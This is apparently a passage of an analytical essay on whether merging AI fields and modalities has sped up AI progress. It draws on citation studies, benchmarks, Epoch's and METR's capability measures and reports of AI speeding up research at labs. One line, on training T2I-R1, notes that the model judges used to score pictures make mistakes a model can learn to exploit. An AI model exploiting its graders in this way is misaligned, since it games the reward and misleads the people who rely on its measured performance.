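The median delay fell from 25 months to 7, but most of the difference comes from images and robots, which both gained the skill through a shared network. o1 could already take in images, so researchers didn't have to apply the method to them separately. Google DeepMind built its robot model on Gemini, which had already learned to reason in text. Where researchers did have to apply the method afresh, trained reasoning took 6 months to reach sound and 8 to reach image generation, compared with 10 and 8 for the transformer. Four fields are too few to prove anything, but the pattern suggests that shared networks have shortened the delays more than shared designs have.

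### How far to trust the comparison

A first demonstration can come years before wide use. The Image Transformer's pictures were 32 pixels wide, and OpenAI's DALL·E, the first transformer-based image generator to attract much public attention, came 43 months after the original transformer. There was a similar delay in bringing trained reasoning to voice. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) presents GPT-Realtime-2, released in May 2026, as the company's first voice model with "GPT-5-class reasoning". The release came 20 months after o1 and nine months after GPT-5. Choosing different milestones for the table could make the speed-up look larger or make it disappear.

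The starting dates aren't equivalent either, because Google published the transformer's design in full, while OpenAI kept o1's training recipe secret. Outsiders first had a detailed recipe in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1. From then, the method took two months to reach sound and four to reach image generation.

Trained reasoning is also easier to carry over to another field than the transformer was. Researchers can add it without changing the network's design, and they need only a trained model, a set of problems and a way to check the answers. To adopt the transformer, vision researchers had to replace the whole network and train the new one from scratch.

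A fairer comparison is with attention in its original form, as an addition to existing recurrent networks. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio used it for translation in September 2014. Chorowski and colleagues applied it to speech after three months, and Xu, Ba and colleagues applied it to image captions after five. Both delays are shorter than any in the table except o1's, even though researchers in these fields supposedly couldn't read each other's papers at the time.

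But Cho and Bengio co-wrote all three papers, so the idea may have moved quickly because the same people worked in several fields. A shared design could give every laboratory an advantage that a few well-connected groups already had. In that case, it would do more to increase the number of ideas that spread than to speed up the fastest ones.

AI research had far more people and money in 2024 than in 2017. With more researchers looking for something new to try, someone will test a promising method on speech or robots sooner, even if the fields have nothing else in common. The dates don't distinguish this effect from that of merging.

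### How an advance travels

Advances spread most directly through shared code. If speech and protein researchers both use transformers, a program that computes attention faster helps both groups without either needing to understand the other's work. FlashAttention, which Dao, Fu and colleagues published in 2022, speeds up attention by moving less data in and out of the chip's memory. Chip designers can also concentrate on the few operations that all these networks use.

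Ideas that need adapting spread when researchers read work from other fields. A vision researcher who knows how a transformer works can read a language paper and judge whether its training method might suit images. Karpathy, whose own field was vision, made this point when he wrote that papers and people from all of AI had become relevant to him. Adapting an idea is slower than sharing code because someone still has to run the experiments, and many of them fail.

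A third route is through a shared network. If a model that accepts text and images learns to solve equations from typed problems, it may also be able to solve an equation in a photograph, with no further research. This would be the quickest route because there would be no delay. But it depends on skills transferring between text and images inside the network, and the experiments on training with both showed that transfer can be strong for one skill and absent for another.

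### Evidence from citations and methods

If the fields have merged their methods, their papers should cite each other more. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, tested this with 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. They sorted the conferences into vision, language, machine learning, general AI, and web search. For each pair of fields, they divided the actual number of citations from field i to field j by the number expected if papers cited each other at random:

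R_ij = C_ij / E_ij, where E_ij = (N_i/N)(N_j/N)C

N_i and N_j are the numbers of papers in fields i and j, N is the number in all fields, C_ij is the number of citations from i to j, and C is the total number of citations. Vision accounts for 27% of the papers and machine learning for 22%, so if citations were random, about 6% of them would go from vision papers to machine learning papers. A ratio of 1.3 would mean the actual share is nearly 8%.

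The ratio for vision papers citing machine learning rose from 0.8 to 1.3 over the period, and for language papers it rose from 0.6 to 1.1, so both fields came to rely more on general methods. But vision also cited itself more, with its ratio rising from 4.1 to 6.2, which is evidence against the idea that the boundaries between fields have dissolved. Machine learning cited the other fields little, with ratios of at most 0.3. This pattern suggests that advances spread mainly from machine learning to the other fields, rather than from any field to all the others.

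The measure probably misses some borrowing between vision and language. The transformer began as a translation system, but its inventors presented it at a machine learning conference, so a vision paper that cites it counts as citing machine learning rather than language research. The study also leaves out speech and robotics.

Li and colleagues found that, among papers with at least 25 citations, the average time to reach 25 fell from about 1,150 days to about 700. The drop is weaker evidence of faster spread than it seems. A paper from 2022 could only enter the average if it had collected 25 citations by 2024, so the average leaves out recent papers that gained citations more slowly. The number of papers has also grown, which gives each one more chances to be cited.

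Links between fields also began to grow closer well before the transformer. According to *We are Who We Cite* (2023), when natural language processing papers cited computer science, the share of those citations going to machine learning rose from 3.9% to 10.1% in the 1980s.

Counting the methods researchers use is a more direct way to measure this spread. *AI Marker-based Large-scale AI Literature Mining* (2020) measured how widely researchers applied each year's new methods to different datasets within the next two years. Newer methods spread faster, and by 2019 researchers had used the transformer on many kinds of data. But the number of datasets and papers was also growing, which may explain some of the speedup, and a method can reach a new dataset without leaving its field.

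Even in language research, where it began, the transformer took years to displace earlier methods. *Citations Are Late* (2026) reports that the share of language research using recurrent models fell from a peak of 43% in 2016 to 7% in 2022, while the transformer's share rose from zero to 47%. Three citation-based measures of disruption stayed close to zero throughout. If such measures can miss the largest recent change of method in language research, low scores elsewhere are weak evidence that no smaller change occurred.

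### Methods that spread slowly or not at all

Vision researchers adopted the transformer but kept using convolutions. According to Quanta Magazine, the leading system on the ImageNet test at the start of 2022 combined a transformer with convolutions, and an updated Vision Transformer was second. Systems that used convolutions alone had almost dropped out of the top ten. Newer models still use convolutions, for instance in the layers that turn sound into tokens for Qwen3.5-Omni.

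Diffusion has spread to some fields more successfully than others. Ho, Jain and Abbeel showed in June 2020 that it could generate high-quality images, and other researchers have since used it for video, weather, proteins and robot movements. *Diffusion-LM*, from a team at Stanford, applied it to text in May 2022, but most language models still predict one token at a time. A single network can use both methods, as Transfusion does by predicting text one token at a time and generating images with diffusion.

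Training a model to reason requires a reliable way to tell good answers from bad ones. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but it can't easily decide whether a picture looks sad enough. T2I-R1 used other models to judge its pictures, and those judges make mistakes that a model can learn to exploit. Robots also need real time to practice. A single arm making one attempt every 30 seconds would need about 83 hours to make 10,000 attempts, while a language model can write 10,000 answers in parallel. Simulators help, but a skill learned in simulation may fail on a real object.

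Some techniques work only on certain kinds of data. Vision researchers can double a collection of photographs by mirroring them, because a mirrored photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but a sentence read backwards is usually nonsense.

### The same problem as text, as an image and by voice

If a model could apply a new skill to every type of input at once, it should do equally well on a problem whether the user types it, photographs it or reads it aloud. Several studies have tested this by changing only the form of the question.

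*VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 models on 1,500 questions, presented both as typed text and as images of the same text. GPT-5.2's score fell from 69.5% with text to 57.8% with images, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's fell only from 81.9% to 80.3%. A model can therefore avoid a large drop, but being good with text doesn't guarantee that it will.

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, investigated why models do worse when text is shown as an image. The small open model Qwen3-VL-8B solved 94% of school mathematics problems when they were typed and 31% when they were pictures of text. When the researchers had it transcribe each picture and then gave it the transcript as a new typed question, it solved 95%. The model could read the problems and do the mathematics, but it didn't reason properly when working directly from an image. Across the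 models, answers to pictures were 5 to 19 times shorter than answers to typed questions and often skipped the working.

Sun and colleagues largely removed the gap with a small amount of further training, which taught models to respond to pictures with the reasoning they had produced for typed questions. This is encouraging because it means the skill was already in the network, but someone still had to notice the problem and fix it. The size of the gap also depends on the picture. Changing the font could move accuracy by up to 47 points, and on questions about real scientific papers, most models did better with images of the pages than with the extracted text.

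Models do worse with pictures of objects than with pictures of words. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaced words such as "cards" in 1,516 general-knowledge questions with pictures of the things they name. Accuracy fell for all 42 models tested, by an average of 19.6 percentage points. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, lost 4.2 points, and the weakest lost 47.4. Adding blank white images to the original text changed accuracy by at most one point, so the extra length didn't cause the drop.

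Some of this loss comes from ambiguous pictures. Two people asked to choose what a picture showed were right about 90% of the time, and questions averaged between four and five pictures each. If the mistakes were independent, a person would misread at least one picture in more than a third of the questions. But the pictures can't explain the difference between the models, because all the models received the same ones.

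Models trained to reason lost 10.1 points on average, compared with 25.5 for the others. Asking the other models to think step by step didn't reliably help, and ten times as much training computation reduced the gap by only about 2.8 points. Hua and colleagues suspect that reasoning training explains the smaller loss. If they are right, that is good evidence of a skill spreading through a shared network, but the reasoning models may also be newer and better trained in other ways.

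The reported gaps for voice are larger. In *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested two OpenAI models on competition mathematics problems. GPT-5 scored 74.8% in text, and GPT-realtime scored 6.1% by voice. Because these are different models, the gap shows how far OpenAI's voice product lagged behind its text product, not how much one model loses when it hears a problem instead of reading it.

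*τ-Voice* (2026) helps explain the gap between voice and text models. On customer-service tasks with clear speech, the best voice system succeeded 51% of the time. In text, GPT-4.1, which has no trained reasoning, succeeded 54% of the time, and GPT-5, which does, succeeded 85% of the time. The voice system had nearly caught up with ordinary text models but lacked most of the improvement from reasoning. With realistic noise and accents, its success rate fell to 38%.

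Comparing speech and text within one model gives a more moderate result. *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested two models on several kinds of reasoning problem, and for most kinds the gap between speech and text was less than eight points. The exception was a puzzle about which people are lying, where the models scored 87% and 92% in text but dropped to the level of guessing in speech. Prompting them to list the people first raised their accuracy by 16 and 24 points. The models seem to have trouble keeping track of who said what in speech, which is a much narrower problem than a general inability to reason.

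By May 2026, voice models had caught up on some tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new voice model brings GPT-5-level reasoning to real-time conversations* reports that GPT-Realtime-2 scored 96.6% on spoken reasoning questions, compared with 81.4% for its predecessor. According to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, the model takes 2.33 seconds to start answering at the high reasoning setting that produces this score, and 1.12 seconds at the minimal setting, where its score drops to 71.8%. A comfortable conversation needs a reply within about half a second, which leaves little time for the lengthy step-by-step work that makes reasoning models accurate.

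## Has merging made AI progress measurably faster?

Robots and voice assistants have benefited from research on text, but that doesn't show that AI as a whole is now advancing faster. To find out whether it is, we need a measure of the overall pace and some idea of where a speed-up from merging would appear.

### A simple model of shared research

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose there are n fields, and the researchers in each produce r improvements a year. Each field can also use a share s of the improvements from every other field. Its pace is then

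pace = r(1 + s(n − 1))

With five fields, each field's pace is r, the pace of its own research, if no improvements carry over between fields (s = 0). If a tenth of each field's improvements also work in the other four (s = 0.1), the pace is 1.4r, which is 40% faster. It rises to 3r if half of them do and to 5r if all of them do.

This version assumes that fields share equally in all directions, which is unrealistic. Training on text helps a model with images much more than the reverse, and vision papers cite machine learning far more than machine learning papers cite vision. Let s_ij be the share of field j's improvements that field i can use:

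pace_i = r_i + Σ s_ij r_j

The sum covers what a field receives from all the other fields, so its pace doesn't depend on what it gives them. Suppose text research passes half its improvements to each of four other fields, and those fields share nothing. The four fields advance at 1.5r, while text still advances at r. The average is 1.4r, the same as when all five fields share a tenth of their improvements with each other. But someone who measured only text would conclude that sharing had no effect.

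If text mostly gives and the other fields mostly receive, merging should speed up vision, speech and robotics more than programming or mathematics.

The model leaves out some complications. Researchers in two fields may discover the same improvement independently, in which case sharing adds less than the formula implies. A field that starts borrowing also gets a one-time gain from older ideas, which is easy to mistake for a permanently higher rate. And r changes as companies hire more researchers and buy more chips.

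### What Epoch's index shows

The research organisation Epoch AI combines nearly 40 tests into one measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI explains that a single test can't track progress for long because models usually reach the top of its scale within one to three years.

A smaller index for mathematics, from Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), shows how different tests can share a scale. The probability that model i answers question j correctly is

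p = σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty, and a_j describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If a_j is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and a model two units above it has an 88% chance. A program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together. Two models can then get comparable scores without taking the same test, as long as other models link the tests. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

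According to Epoch AI, the best score on the main index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of roughly 90%.

It is more certain that progress sped up than by how much, because the earlier rate depends heavily on a few old models. Epoch AI's scores rise from 109.0 for Google's GLaM in December 2021 to 127.3 for GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, or about 8 points a year. If we start instead from GPT-3.5, which scored 118.6 in March 2022, the rise is only about 4 points a year, and the later pace is more than three times as fast rather than twice as fast. Epoch warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, and GLaM's could plausibly be anywhere from 89 to 116.

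In April 2026, Epoch published a more careful test on four measures: the main index, METR's measure of task length, the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. The analysts compared eight curves, including a straight line, a line with a bend, and several curves that keep getting steeper. They fitted each curve to the earliest models, used it to predict later ones, then added another result and repeated this. They chose in advance to judge the curves mainly by predictions up to six months ahead.

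Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate straight lines described the data best overall, one for models trained to reason at length before answering and one for the rest. The reasoning models' line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch doesn't claim to know the exact rate.

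WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a real change.

### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. If h is the horizon and t is the time a person needs, the fitted chance of success is

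p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

where β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and β at 0.6, a typical value, a model would succeed at about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. The horizon measures a task's difficulty for people, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need only a few minutes.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. In its comparison, Epoch dates the acceleration on this measure to October 2024 and estimates it at 40%. METR published a new version of the measure with longer tasks in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.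 At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3 times when it doubles every seven months.

These measurements have become harder to make as models have improved. To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Its estimated horizon was 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) concluded that the apparent acceleration in the preceding months might be a statistical artefact. In May, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then used. The longer tasks in the November version should help, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*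 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that measurement is still becoming harder.

Whether progress has accelerated, and by how much, also depends on the scale. If models' time horizon goes from one hour to two and then to four over two equal periods, progress is steady when we count doublings and accelerating when we count hours. *General capability*, an essay from August 2026, points out that Epoch's index has a similar problem. Modelling assumptions determine the size of its intervals, so nobody can show that a rise from 130 to 140 is the same amount of progress as a rise from 140 to 150.

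### Why the timing doesn't identify the cause

Epoch's index started to rise faster in April 2024, and OpenAI announced GPT-4o, its first unified model, in May, but the individual scores don't support a connection between the two. GPT-4o first scored 128.3, one point above GPT-4 Turbo, and its November version reached 129.8. In December, the reasoning model o1 scored 142.3. The index may reflect little of GPT-4o's ability to hear and speak, but in that case those abilities can't explain why the index rose faster.

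Reasoning models are a better explanation, although they don't fit the date perfectly either. OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024, five months after Epoch's break. A sudden jump can make a fitted line bend too early, and METR's measure puts the change closer to o1's release.

Even if reasoning models account for the acceleration, we don't know which part of them matters most. Epoch notes that within a few months developers used more reinforcement learning, let models write out their reasoning, and devoted more computation to each answer. Companies were also spending more on training and research in general. Merging was under way too, but more gradually. Karpathy described the fields' methods as nearly identical in 2021, well before either break, so a shared method doesn't easily explain why progress accelerated in 2024.

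The fairest way to separate these causes would be to train two series of models over several generations. Both series would get the same text, the same computation for learning from text, and the same reinforcement learning, but only one would also learn from images and sound. The researchers would compare how quickly each series improved, on written problems and on tasks that require seeing or hearing. If b is the yearly improvement before and after a given date, the part due to merging would be

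(b_after − b_before for the multimodal series) − (b_after − b_before for the text series)

Suppose both series improve by 8 points a year at first, and later the text series improves by 14 points a year and the multimodal series by 15. Merging would then explain one of the multimodal series' seven extra points. Wu and colleagues made a similar comparison when they replaced images with blank vectors, but only at a single moment and with small models. Repeating the experiment at the frontier for several years would be expensive, and half the money would go to a product the company knew was weaker.

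Existing models allow a crude comparison. The Chinese company DeepSeek's main language models handled only text in 2024 and 2025, while the leading American models also accepted images. DeepSeek-V2 scored 125.5 on Epoch's index in May 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 144.7 in September 2025, a rise of about 14 points a year. The best score from any company rose by about 16 points a year over the same period. DeepSeek's text-only models therefore improved nearly as fast as the frontier and much faster than the earlier rate of 8 points a year.

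This comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek had different engineers and less computing power, and could learn from its competitors' published research and their models' answers. It also used transformers and reasoning training, as its competitors did, so the comparison can't measure the effect of shared methods. But it makes it unlikely that a shared network for text and images caused most of the acceleration on this index.

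### Does progress differ between domains?

An overall index can't show whether merging sped up the fields that had the most to gain. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) gives a partial answer by estimating time horizons from nine existing benchmarks and data on Tesla's driving software. METR could estimate both the horizon and β where it had results for individual tasks, or for groups of easy and hard tasks. When it had only an overall score, it assumed a β of 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score.

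| Domain | Time horizon in early 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | about 50 to 200 minutes or more | doubled every 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a web page's code | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | measured by a different method | doubled about every 20 months |
| Questions about videos | not meaningful, but models answered more than half the questions on hour-long videos | not estimated |

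METR places computer use about two years behind software and mathematics. At one doubling every four months, two years is six doublings, or a factor of 64, which fits the gap in the table. Computer use is therefore far behind in capability but improving at a similar rate.

We don't know how quickly computer use would have improved without help from language models, so this isn't clear evidence against merging. A field that benefits from progress in every other field should improve faster than one that doesn't, but far more people were probably working on programming and mathematics. If computer use improved as quickly with fewer people working on it, help from language models is a natural explanation.

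Tesla's driving software, a specialised system, improved much more slowly than general models did at using computers. That is what we would expect if specialised systems gain less from advances in other fields, but driving also differs from computer use in many other ways. A car has to avoid rare and dangerous mistakes on public roads, while an agent that clicks the wrong button can usually try again. The growth rates also aren't strictly comparable, because METR measured how long the car drove between failures.

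This way of measuring doesn't work for video. A question about an hour-long film may depend on two short scenes, so a longer film isn't necessarily a harder problem. METR ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 video questions and found almost no relationship between its success and the length of the relevant scenes. We can still track the percentage of correct answers over time, but we can't compare it with a doubling time for software.

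The computer-use estimates are also rough. OSWorld, in which the model sees screenshots, was the study's only test of this kind, and METR had only overall scores for it. In 2025, Epoch AI reported that people completed about 73% of OSWorld's tasks, taking a median of 112 seconds, and that the best AI systems completed a little over 40%. These scores are too old to describe current agents. By extrapolation, a two-minute horizon that doubled every four months from March 2025 would have reached about an hour by November 2026, much longer than a typical OSWorld task.

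Visual reasoning tests from 2026 suggest that progress with text carries over to images more in some models than in others. On VISTA-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did almost as well with pictures of text as with typed text, while GPT-5.2 did much worse with the pictures. In the model above, s would be high for Gemini and lower for GPT-5.2, even though both Google and OpenAI merged text and images. The amount of sharing seems to depend on how a model is trained as well as on whether it accepts both kinds of data.

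### What a model gains by seeing a screen

The best argument that merging speeds up progress is that it widens the range of tasks a model can attempt. Most office software was made for people who look at a screen and use a mouse. A text-only model can't check whether a chart overlaps a paragraph, read a scanned invoice, or find an unlabelled button in an old accounting program. A model that can see the screen could potentially use any program without anyone first building a special connection to it.

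Merging can greatly increase the measured pace of progress even if vision doesn't improve reasoning. On a test that is half written problems and half on-screen tasks, a text-only model that improves by 10 points a year on the written half gains only 5 points overall, because it can't do the other half. A multimodal model that improves by 10 points a year on both halves gains 10 overall. Merging would then double the rate of improvement on the whole test without changing the rate on written problems. An office worker might therefore see AI improve twice as fast even though a programmer would see no difference.

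How much of this comes from vision depends on whether a task needs it. A web page, for instance, can also be read as text that lists its headings, links and buttons. METR found short horizons both on WebArena, which gives models this kind of text, and on OSWorld, which gives them pictures of the screen. If vision were the main difficulty, models should have done much better on WebArena. Remembering what they had already tried, or recovering from a wrong click, may have been harder than reading the screen.

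Models also clicked inaccurately. According to METR, OSWorld's developers traced 75% of the failures they examined to this problem. A model may identify "Save" as the right button and still miss it. Better vision could fix this, but so could a tool that numbers the buttons and lets the model select one by number, which would require no improvement to the model itself.

Vision may also help a model learn. After an agent tries to book a meeting, for example, a program can check whether the meeting appears in the calendar and reward the agent if it does. That makes computer use suitable for reinforcement learning, much like programming, so an advance in this kind of training could improve both. The similar growth rates for computer use and software are consistent with this but don't establish it.

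### Text at the frontier

The main evidence against a large effect is that AI has improved fastest at programming and mathematics, which consist mostly of text. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, but all three concentrate on these subjects, and it warns that other abilities may not have sped up in the same way. Programming and mathematics suit reinforcement learning because their answers are easy to check automatically, an advantage that has little to do with how many modalities a model handles.

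METR's November update included tasks whose results are harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review article about the update. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks can be done entirely in text, so vision and speech would probably not have helped.

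The leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also still produce only text. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in his weekly newsletter, *AI #195*, that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were tied on Epoch's index in mid-November 2026. A company can therefore compete at the frontier without building one network that also generates images and speech.

But these models do take in images, so they are poor evidence against merging inputs. Text is also a flexible output, because a model can write a command to click a point on the screen, a program that draws a diagram, or a request to an image generator. Engineers get much of the practical benefit of other outputs this way without training the main network to produce them.

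DeepSeek's models are the more relevant evidence on inputs because they couldn't process images. They improved nearly as fast on an index that mostly tests written work. On a test made up of screenshots, they would have scored close to zero until someone added vision. The two arguments are easier to reconcile if we separate capabilities. Merging has probably done little to speed up progress in programming and mathematics, but it lets models apply that progress to visual tasks.

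### Could merging speed up AI research itself?

If merged models make better AI researchers, even a small advantage could grow, because better models would help build the next ones. AI already seems to be speeding up research at some companies. In November 2026, METR published a study of Anthropic, based on 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviews. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the reason.

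Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. Anthropic's researchers mostly used the models as assistants and seldom let them work alone. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and a researcher who writes code faster may still wait days for an experiment to finish.

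The public can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also notes that the index covers easily verified tasks and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, either of which would exaggerate the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and that its rate did not otherwise change. The case for a lasting acceleration relies partly on unreleased models.

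Merging is unlikely to explain why the pace at Anthropic roughly doubled. Its released models had accepted images since March 2024 and still produced only text, so their modalities did not change during that time.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that required code for running finished models.

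Vision could help with monitoring, which often involves looking at graphs, but an agent can read the same numbers from a log file. OpenAI doesn't report how its agents would perform without images. A simple experiment would be to give the same agent the same research tasks with and without images. Until somebody does this, we can conclude little about merging from the high success rate for monitoring.

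The evidence that AI speeds up research is mixed. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that models handle much shorter tasks inside OpenAI and Google than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing. He finds that the length of real OpenAI research tasks that models can complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Real projects involve unclear goals and missing information, which test designers usually remove.

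METR found a similar limit in a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and each further 1% improvement took them around 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. The older GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The task is again almost entirely code. It also started from a program that people had already optimised heavily, so the results are weak evidence of how AI would do on a newer problem.

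A shared method could also help human researchers, because one team could maintain the software for text, images and sound instead of three teams solving the same problem. Kaiser and colleagues hoped for this in 2017. The expectation is reasonable, but none of these studies measures how much work a shared method saves.

Merging may do more to spread an acceleration between fields than to start one. Suppose AI assistants double the output of text research from r to 2r, while robotics researchers still produce r. If robotics can use half of what text research discovers, its pace rises from 1.5r to 2r, even though its own researchers work no faster. If the fields share nothing, robotics stays at r. A faster way to train a language model won't necessarily help a robot grip a cup, and the share of discoveries that carries over in practice is unknown.

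## Can merging slow progress down or spread its failures?

Shared methods and networks also have drawbacks. If nearly all researchers work on transformers, they may overlook something better, which would slow progress. A fault in a shared network can reach every product built on it, which would make AI less reliable even if progress continued. Teams at a company that relies on one model have to agree on its budget and release date, and the model's safeguards have to work for every kind of input it accepts.

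### What a dominant method crowds out

Physicists value unified theories because they explain things. The kinetic theory of gases, for instance, shows why several separately discovered laws hold. In *Should attention be all we need?*, Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) argue that the transformer's success in many fields explains much less. Researchers can't fully explain why the same design works for sentences and photographs, and a network that handles both may use a few general mechanisms or many separate ones. But they accept that a shared design lets researchers read papers from other fields and borrow their tools.

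They worry most about path dependency, where early choices become harder to reverse over time. Someone who wants to classify photographs without a neural network has less software to build on, fewer colleagues with useful experience and a smaller chance of an exciting result. Each year of work on neural networks widens the gap. A better method could therefore lose just because nobody has put the same effort into it.

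One of their examples is metric learning, which trains a network to place similar items close together. Researchers published new methods for a decade, but a later comparison that adjusted for growth in computing power found very little progress. Another is the convolutional network, which vision researchers seemed to be abandoning. After a team added some of the engineering improvements found in transformers, convolutional networks competed with transformers on large image collections. This example partly supports the opposite view, because the older method caught up by borrowing from the newer one.

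A research idea can also win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Hooker (2020) describes this in *The Hardware Lottery*, using neural networks as the main example. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow for large networks. Deep networks became widely accepted only after 2012, when researchers trained them on graphics chips, which do thousands of multiplications at once. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

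Neural networks now benefit from the same effect. Chip companies design their products around large matrix multiplications, so a method that needs other operations runs slowly and looks worse than it is. Hooker's example is capsule networks, which are meant to represent how the parts of an object fit together. Spiking networks, whose units respond only when their inputs change, use less energy, but they are poorly suited to standard chips and have never become popular.

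*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) argues that the hardware lottery can also speed up research by concentrating effort on methods that run well on existing chips. But it warns that companies may neglect alternatives, such as generating text by diffusion.

In the model of five fields sharing research, if merging raises the share of improvements that work elsewhere from a tenth to a half, a field's pace rises from 1.4r to 3r, where r is the field's own output. Merging would then slow the fields down only if it also cut r by more than 53%. But this calculation treats all improvements as equal, and the critics mainly worry about missing a rare breakthrough worth hundreds of ordinary improvements.

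### Has AI research become narrower?

In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of narrowing in 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They applied the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, to how often each keyword appeared. It is 0 if all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 if a few dominate. The coefficient had been flat for decades, even after deep learning took off in 2012, but rose from 0.26 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2025. AI's share of the papers grew from 40% to more than 55% over the same years.

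Lu and colleagues also tracked ideas over time, counting a noun as an idea if it appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years. The share of new ideas rose after each breakthrough and then declined. The number of ideas in use eventually fell too, modestly after the 2012 breakthrough in vision and sharply after the transformer. They conclude that a bigger breakthrough captures more of the field's attention and uses up the variety of ideas that the next one would have come from.

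The keyword result is good evidence that researchers' attention has narrowed, but counting new nouns is a poor way to measure new ideas. "Attention" and "diffusion" were ordinary words before they became the names of methods, so the count could miss two of the most important ideas of the period. The study also doesn't measure whether AI systems improved more slowly, and the capability indexes suggest that they improved faster after 2024. But Lu and colleagues are making an argument about the next breakthrough, so they could be right even if progress is fast today. They also say they have too few years of data since 2022 to be sure about the most recent decline.

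*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) measures variety differently, by comparing the words in pairs of papers. It finds no change in physics or mathematics after 2022, while computer science has converged on deep learning and generative AI. It also shows that such measures can mislead. Papers in health and life sciences seemed to become much more alike, but removing 105 stock phrases eliminated most of the effect.

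The change has been largest in language research. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 5 papers on large language models at the ACL conference in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Vision research has remained more varied. According to *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026), seven of the ten topics that grew fastest between 2019–2021 and 2022–2024 were in vision, including three-dimensional scenes and video. The five topics that declined most were all in machine learning, including classical statistical inference and learning from graphs. Researchers therefore still work on many problems, but they seem to use fewer kinds of method, which is the loss that Fishman and Hancox-Li predicted.

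### LeCun's alternative

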